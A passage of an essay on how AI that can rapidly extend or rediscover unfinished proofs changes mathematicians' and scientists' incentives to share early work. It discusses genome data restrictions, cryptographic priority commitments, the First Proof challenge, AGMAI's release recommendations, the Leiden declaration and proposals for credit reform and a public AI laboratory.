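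So restricted access mostly kept out people with unexpected uses for the mice. A scientist who shows early work only to colleagues she trusts also excludes such people, much as a closed group would have excluded the strangers who improved the bound on prime gaps.

The American Economic Association's summary of the published version reports no sign of the drop in new mice that economists might expect once everyone could use them. This is encouraging, but the academics who made the mice were still cited, and more often, whereas a mathematician may not be cited when a machine completes their half-proof.

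Williams studied a milder restriction. The company Celera raced the Human Genome Project and published a draft genome in February 2001. It let academics use its data free for non-commercial research, but made companies negotiate a licence for any product. Some drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access. Anyone could use a gene freely once the public project had sequenced it, and by 2003 the project had sequenced all of Celera's genes. Celera's restrictions covered 1,682 of 27,882 known genes and lasted up to two years.

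Williams found that by 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3 percent of Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others. But the public project had sequenced some medically important genes first, so Celera's genes may have been less interesting from the start. Adjusting for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001 reduced the gap to between 20 and 30 percent.

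Two further tests address this problem more directly. In one, Williams followed the same genes over time and found that publications rose as soon as a gene became free to use. In the other, she compared 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with 635 that became public in 2003. Nothing known about the genes beforehand predicted which group they would fall into. Scientists were soon publishing on both groups at about the same rate, but the second group still lagged in how many genes had a known link to a trait. The data fit a model in which one extra year of restriction leads to a year of lost research that nobody makes up.

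Williams does not conclude that the world would have been better off without Celera. The public project moved its completion date up from 2005 to 2003 after Celera entered the race, and the benefit of finishing earlier may have outweighed the harm from the restrictions.

In both studies, companies legally restricted access to data and tools that people knew existed. A scientist who withholds an unfinished result may do less harm than such restrictions, because a rival can rediscover it without a licence, or more, because nobody can ask for something they have never heard of. If Williams's lost year is a good guide, faster research makes withholding more harmful, since other people could have done more with the result in that year.

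### What authors would hold back first

Mathematicians have the least protection against others extending their work. The young mathematicians' replies suggest that they will withhold questions and ideas first. A finished proof has to be public to earn credit, and publishing it reveals the method.

Laboratory biologists would more likely withhold data and materials. If a model can suggest sensible next experiments, an idea alone is worth less, while lab mice and unpublished measurements are worth more. Some geneticists have already refused to share theirs because they wanted to protect papers they had yet to write. Authors can also share data in a form that others can't easily build on. *The Sequenced Angiosperm Genomes and Genome Databases*, a review of plant genomics, suggests that databases can let visitors search a genome without letting them download it. A botanist can then look up one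 gene but can't run a new analysis of the whole genome.

In machine learning, companies withhold methods, but an academic needs to publish hers to earn credit, so she might post the paper and delay the code. Delaying the code used to slow rivals by weeks. It would protect her less now that agents can do most of the engineering, and she may be tempted to leave details out of the paper itself. Readers would then find it harder to check whether her result is real.

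Like mathematicians, and for the same reason, astronomers would probably withhold their choice of targets, and analysts of public economic data would probably withhold their questions.

Automated laboratories, in which software plans experiments and robots carry them out, would make biologists' incentives to share early work more like mathematicians'. Suppose that the biologist in the earlier example still needs a year to finish, but a company's automated laboratory can repeat her method and take the next step in a month. Her chance of finishing first after posting would fall from 67 percent to 8 percent. Posting would then be worthwhile only if her partial result earned about 4.5 times as much credit as the remaining step, close to the mathematician's 4.9. These figures, like the others in the model, are invented, and they hold only if the robots can do everything the step requires.

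Work with cells in dishes or with standard chemicals would be the first that others could quickly extend, because anyone can order the materials. Work with rare samples would change less. A study of whether patients survive for five years would still take five years, and the hospital that enrolled them would still hold their records.

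## Rules and tools that could protect early sharing

Genome scientists and astronomers have agreements and archives that protect people who share data early, whereas mathematicians have mostly relied on courtesy. During 2026, mathematicians proposed many rules and tools to support that courtesy. Some would make it safer to post a partial result, either by letting the author keep more credit when somebody else finishes the work or by slowing down people who start from her preprint. Others would protect her against a rival who finds the same result independently, but this also makes waiting safer, so it may lead her to share less.

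### Proving a date without showing the work

Galileo scrambled the 37 letters of a Latin sentence about Saturn and sent the anagram to other astronomers. If someone else had announced the same sighting, he could have unscrambled the letters to show that he had made it first. Johannes Kepler tried to solve the anagram and instead came up with a sentence about two moons of Mars. In 1676 Newton similarly hid a statement about his calculus in a letter meant for Leibniz. Leibniz could learn nothing from it, and it did not prevent their later quarrel.

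Kepler misread the anagram because the same letters can spell several sentences. A dishonest author could exploit this by waiting to see which sentence turned out to be true. A cryptographic fingerprint removes that weakness, and the mathematician with half a proof could use one as follows.

1. She saves the half-proof as a file, $T$, and adds a long random string of characters, $s$.
2. She runs both through a public formula called a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a fingerprint $h = H(s,T)$ of 64 characters.
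3. She posts $h$ somewhere that records the date and doesn't let her edit it later.
4. When she is ready, she publishes $s$ and $T$. Anyone can run the same formula and check that the result is $h$.

Changing a single comma in the file would produce a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one, so she can't swap the text later. Rivals can't work backwards from the fingerprint to the proof, and the random string stops them from guessing what the file says. Without it, if the file said only that a conjecture was false, a rival could compute the fingerprints of a few likely sentences and see which one matched.

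The fingerprint proves only that she had the text on that date, not that the proof is right or that she wrote it. She could have fingerprinted a colleague's draft. She could also fingerprint ten different guesses and reveal only the one that turned out to be right, but a register that listed every fingerprint under its owner's name would show that she had made ten.

In the illustrative model, suppose that colleagues give her full credit for the partial result once she reveals the file, even if a rival has published in the meantime. She can then expect

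$$a+b\,\frac{m}{m+r_0}.$$

With a fingerprint, a scientist is sure of $a$, as if she had posted, and her rival works no faster than if she had said nothing, so she does better than with either posting or plain secrecy. When AI speeds up both extension and rediscovery, and the two steps are worth 1 each, she can expect 1.33 with a fingerprint, 1.02 with posting and 0.67 with plain secrecy.

Everyone else loses, because without the fingerprint she would have posted her method. Colleagues would not have to honour the fingerprint fully for her to do better with it than by posting. In this case, she needs to keep just over half of $a$ when a rival publishes first.

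Colleagues may be reluctant to give that much credit for something they could not read. In February 1940 the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin, then a soldier in the French army, sent a manuscript on random processes to the French Academy of Sciences in a sealed envelope. He died that June, and nobody could use the manuscript until the Academy opened the envelope in 2000. Mathematicians now admire the work, which anticipated parts of a theory that Kiyosi Itô developed in the 1940s.

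A deadline would reduce this loss. The Protein Data Bank keeps structures secret for at most one year, and a preprint server could set the same limit for proofs. An author who needs a year on average has a 39 percent chance of finishing within six months and a 63 percent chance within a year, so the length of the delay would matter a good deal to her. The server could enforce the deadline because it would hold the text, but authors who disliked it could still post fingerprints elsewhere.

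Fingerprints can also make private sharing easier. An author could post one before she gives a seminar, emails a draft or puts her notes into a company's tool. If somebody later disputed what she knew at the time, she could prove it. Buckmaster and Alpöge could have fingerprinted their Euler proof on 22 August and kept polishing it, but that would not have stopped OpenAI from starting work on Navier–Stokes.

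A zero-knowledge proof does more than a fingerprint because it convinces other people that a claim is true without showing them why. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that Google kept a major quantum-computing result secret to prevent misuse, but that this backfired. A mathematician who used a zero-knowledge proof to establish priority would also tell rivals that a proof exists, which is roughly the hint that Huang gave GPT-5.5 Pro.

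### Questions with locked answers

In February 2026, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presented ten questions from the research of eleven mathematicians. They had solved each one in about five pages or less, but had never put the answers online or mentioned them in talks. They uploaded the answers in encrypted form, so that no one could read them without the key, and released them about a week later, on 13 February.

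The mathematicians who issued the challenge wanted to test AI rather than protect their priority. Most of their questions came from lemmas, the small theorems that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger one. Mathematicians don't usually publish lemmas on their own, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*, so the group had little to lose by sharing them. A mathematician who did the same with the central question of her next paper would reveal both the question and the fact that it has a short answer.

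The project also shows how hard it is to try an unpublished idea on a commercial model without leaving a copy with the company. The team tested about 20 questions on Google and OpenAI models beforehand, with data sharing for training turned off. Google still kept the conversations for three days and OpenAI for 30. The team read OpenAI's terms as allowing the company to keep a conversation longer after removing the link to the user.

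For a second round in June, the organisers tried the candidate problems only on models whose providers agreed to keep no data, which excluded GPT-5.5 Pro. The models they tried, including weaker versions of GPT-5.5, solved none of the ten problems in late April. About a month later the organisers ran the real test on GPT-5.5 Pro and three programs that academic teams built on public models. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that, for seven of the ten problems, expert referees accepted at least one solution with minor revisions at most. An author who tests her question privately and sees the model fail may therefore learn little about what a rival could do with a stronger system.

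One problem, by the geometer Richard Schwartz, resembled one he had solved in a published paper. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting his earlier proof. Several solutions copied his phrasing, sometimes line by line, as well as his terminology and labels, without citing his paper. The organisers say they would have flagged a human author who did this for plagiarism. A mathematician's published proof can help a machine answer that mathematician's next question, and the machine's write-up may omit the citation that would have given the mathematician partial credit.

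### What mathematicians asked of AI companies

Rules for AI companies could restore some of that credit. On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its new internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company had not yet published the solutions and wanted advice on how to release them.

Nine people, including Gowers, Vakil and the physicist Edward Witten, agreed to advise AI companies as a group called AGMAI. According to AGMAI, OpenAI first approached some of them about an advisory board, and they set up an independent one instead. They take no payment and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, accepts that companies can ignore the group, but he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about poor releases if they refused to say how to do better.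 Jérôme Buzzi replied under the post that companies could easily have hired academics to advise them if they had cared about academic standards.

The group asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. On 29 September it published recommendations that it said a clear plurality of respondents supported. A plurality can be less than half, and the respondents were self-selected. The recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* depend on whether a person understands the proof. If a mathematician does, they should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks as usual. If nobody does, the company has to do more. A week later OpenAI released its hundreds of papers, saying it had drawn on the group's advice.

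| What the group asked for | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Said it was important to continue |
| Search the literature and cite earlier ideas, even if the model found them independently | Promised better citations in future releases |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub page, with rules for revisions, while exploring alternatives |
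| Publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for each result | Published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and estimates of computing |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Published figures on how many problems it had tried |
| Check proofs in Lean as far as possible | Did so for some of the papers and promised more |
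| Pay for people to understand the results, through existing nonprofit institutions | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

For the author of a partial result, the citation rule matters most. If companies followed it, she would keep more of her credit after a machine finished her theorem. The group also asked companies to document how they came to use AI on each problem. If OpenAI had done this for Navier–Stokes from the start, readers could have seen when the company first considered an outside force.

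Stopping the private tests would protect authors more directly, because it would slow both extension and rediscovery by the strongest systems. OpenAI rejected this request. The Association for Human Mathematics argued that the company had ignored the group's central point, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Even if every company had agreed to stop, hobbyists and rival academics could still have used public models. The rules on release also apply only once a company has a proof, so they give an author no time to finish, unlike the agreements that reserved some analyses for genome scientists.

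Mathematicians can't force a company to follow these rules, but they can refuse to accept its papers. Huiberts (2026) says in *This is normal bad work* that someone who submits a badly explained proof normally has to revise it, and that the ideas don't enter the canon until the explanation improves. This gives an academic a strong reason to comply, but much less reason to a company that wants to show what its model can do, especially when Lean has already confirmed the theorem.

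Volunteers have taken on some of the work instead. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts to rewrite OpenAI's papers and complete their citations. If they succeed, some authors will get their credit back, but the group had said that companies should do this work rather than leave it to mathematicians afterwards. Alpöge's Riemann proof came out in November without a readable paper, so the industry was not yet routinely following the recommendations.

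### The Leiden declaration

Mathematicians had begun writing general principles well before the disputes of September. About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, historians and other scholars met at Leiden University in September 2025, and a working group of 16 spent the next eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 June.

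In their declaration, Alper and colleagues ask mathematicians to disclose the AI tools they use, to actively look for the sources behind a machine's argument, and to say so if they can't trace them. They also call for publishing agreements that let authors keep their work out of training data. Those agreements wouldn't stop a rival from pasting an author's preprint into a chatbot or letting an agent find it online, because neither requires training a model on it.

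Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* points out that individuals and companies can put some of the principles into practice by disclosing AI use and crediting earlier research, but regulating the industry needs governments or large organisations. The working group acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognised role in companies' decisions.

The International Mathematical Union, the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society, an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University and the initiative behind Lean's mathematics library have all endorsed the declaration. More than 4,400 people have signed it. An endorsement doesn't bind members, but mathematical societies also run journals and award prizes, and they could require proper attribution for both.

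profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, objects that the recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values, though the author praises what they say about attribution. Proving a theorem directly earns a mathematician one line on a CV. Invitations, grants and promotion come later and depend on other people giving credit, often by citing the work. An AI-generated proof that doesn't cite the earlier theorem can therefore cost its author much more than one reference.

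### Changing what earns credit

Hiring committees have more power over individual mathematicians than any declaration does. On 22 and 23 October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss how research should change. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends giving credit for asking new questions and for meaningful partial progress, including when AI-generated work overlaps with that progress. It also recommends moving away from mainly rewarding the first proof of a result, particularly when AI tools can produce the argument with little work.

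Both changes favor early posting in the illustrative model, because more credit for the partial result raises $a$ and less credit for an easy last step lowers $b$. But the change would have to be large. When AI speeds up only extension, an author should post only if the last step earns at most about a fifth as much credit as her partial result. Few committees would give so little credit for completing a famous theorem, though they might for a routine last step that a chatbot can find in an afternoon.

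Many departments would also have to adopt these changes. A doctoral student may apply to 50 departments, and if only five value partial progress, she still has to impress the other 45 with finished theorems. The summit urged departments to adopt whatever changes they could immediately, as Harlev had a month earlier.

The summit also suggested that departments might, for now, accept research statements that don't mention future plans. Applicants normally describe their best ideas in these statements, and any committee member could give those ideas to a model. Omitting future plans protects applicants' questions, but it also deprives the committee of good evidence about who asks good questions, a skill the summit wants to reward.

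It can take years to tell whether a question was good, but hiring committees make decisions every year. If a model answers the question within a day, a committee may wrongly conclude that the question was easy. And if people could get jobs just by posing problems, they could use machines to invent thousands of problems.

An author could also earn credit for explaining a theorem after somebody else has proved it. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026), who makes popular mathematics videos, proposes academic credit for "motivated explanation", similar to the credit mathematicians have given for new proofs. A mathematician who posted a half-proof would often be the best person to explain how a machine completed it, since she knows the method. Posting becomes worthwhile for her once the explanation earns about 80 percent as much credit as the proof, assuming that AI speeds up only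 extension, that the partial result and the last step are worth 1 each, and that she can always write the explanation when somebody else finishes first. However, a company's model might write a good explanation first, and she would then lose that credit too.

On 5 September, the day OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes solution, Tao (2026) proposed that AI companies compete to be first with a new mathematical insight instead of a solution to an open problem. Such a contest would be harder to judge, because Lean can be used to check a proof but not whether an idea is illuminating.

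Someone who posts a problem could similarly use his "analysis-required" label to tell solvers that a proof alone is not enough and that they should also explain what makes the problem hard and what the solution teaches. The label would not slow anyone down. It could help the person who posed the problem if journals and list curators treated an unexplained solution as incomplete, because she or a colleague could then earn credit for the missing analysis. If journals and curators ignored the label, a company could announce its proof as usual.

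### Disclosing what the machine did

Committees can reduce the credit for an easy machine proof only if they know that a machine found it. Many journals and publishers already have guidelines on disclosing AI use, according to Alper and colleagues, and at least one leading conference, the algorithms conference SODA 2027, has made disclosure compulsory.

The requirement did not work well. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) reports that the conference received about 50 percent more submissions than expected, and that at least 12 of the 42 papers Kretschmer handled were of low quality and relied heavily on AI. The disclosure policy was vague, the organisers rarely punished violations, and only a few honest authors gave enough detail to be useful. One paper's authors admitted that they had never read it. They had submitted it to see whether AI-generated work could get past the referees, and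 planned to use the referees' comments to improve their system.

Kretschmer still wants conferences and journals to require detailed disclosures. For a researcher who shared a partial result, the most useful detail would be which papers and drafts the team that extended it gave the model. If her preprint was among them, that team would have to acknowledge it, however the model phrased the proof. But if machine-made steps earn less credit, people will have more reason to hide them. An editor usually can't tell whether a person or a model found the last lemma, so a disclosure rule would mainly bind honest authors unless journals also asked for logs in disputed cases.

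Some machine-learning venues have tried to control the number of papers instead. Harlev mentions that the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has given more weight to clear writing and limited how many papers an author may submit each year. The ICLR conference has also introduced submission quotas. These rules help reviewers, but a quota gives an author a small reason to save her submission for a complete result. She can still post a partial result as a preprint, though it will count for less when she applies for a job.

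### A public laboratory for AI

None of these reforms gives academics a model as strong as a company's. Dimitris Koukoulopoulos, a number theorist in Montreal, wants governments to provide one. His *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026), named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together, proposes publicly funded AI systems that every researcher could use free at a basic level. People with larger projects would apply for more computing power.

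Koukoulopoulos has in mind people like Julia Stadlmann, who spent two years improving on the Polymath project's record of 246 for gaps between primes. Hers was the first improvement in more than a decade, and AI-assisted efforts surpassed it within days. He objects that organisations with far greater resources can now overshadow years of a young researcher's work almost at once, though he doesn't think anyone should hold back a better result.

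A public system would raise the author's own speed, $m$, so she could post a complete theorem within about a week instead of keeping her half-proof secret for a year. The system would therefore shorten secrecy more than it would encourage people to post partial results. It would also speed up everybody else who used it, including rivals working independently.

The system could also protect unfinished work. Koukoulopoulos wants strong guarantees that no model will reproduce or build on what researchers type into it. A public body has less reason than a company to compete with its users, and governments could require it to open its records to an independent inspector after a complaint like Buckmaster's. Researchers would still have to trust its staff and its security.

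Koukoulopoulos thinks the money may be available. Canada has committed 2 billion Canadian dollars over five years to computing for AI, including up to 1 billion for public supercomputers. The European Union is offering up to 10 billion euros of public money for as many as seven very large AI computing centres, and expects this to attract at least another 20 billion. But these programmes pay mainly for computers, and a public laboratory would also need people who can train models that keep up with private companies' models. A public model that lagged a year behind would protect confidentiality but do little to close the gap in speed.

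It would also have to ration the largest projects, because it could afford only a few efforts on the scale of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes attempt. Researchers would have to explain unfinished ideas to a panel that decided who got the computing power, and the panel would probably include their competitors. Astronomers already accept this when they apply for telescope time. The risk would be greater for mathematicians, because a rival on the panel could try the idea on her own model that evening, while a rival astronomer can't point the telescope herself.
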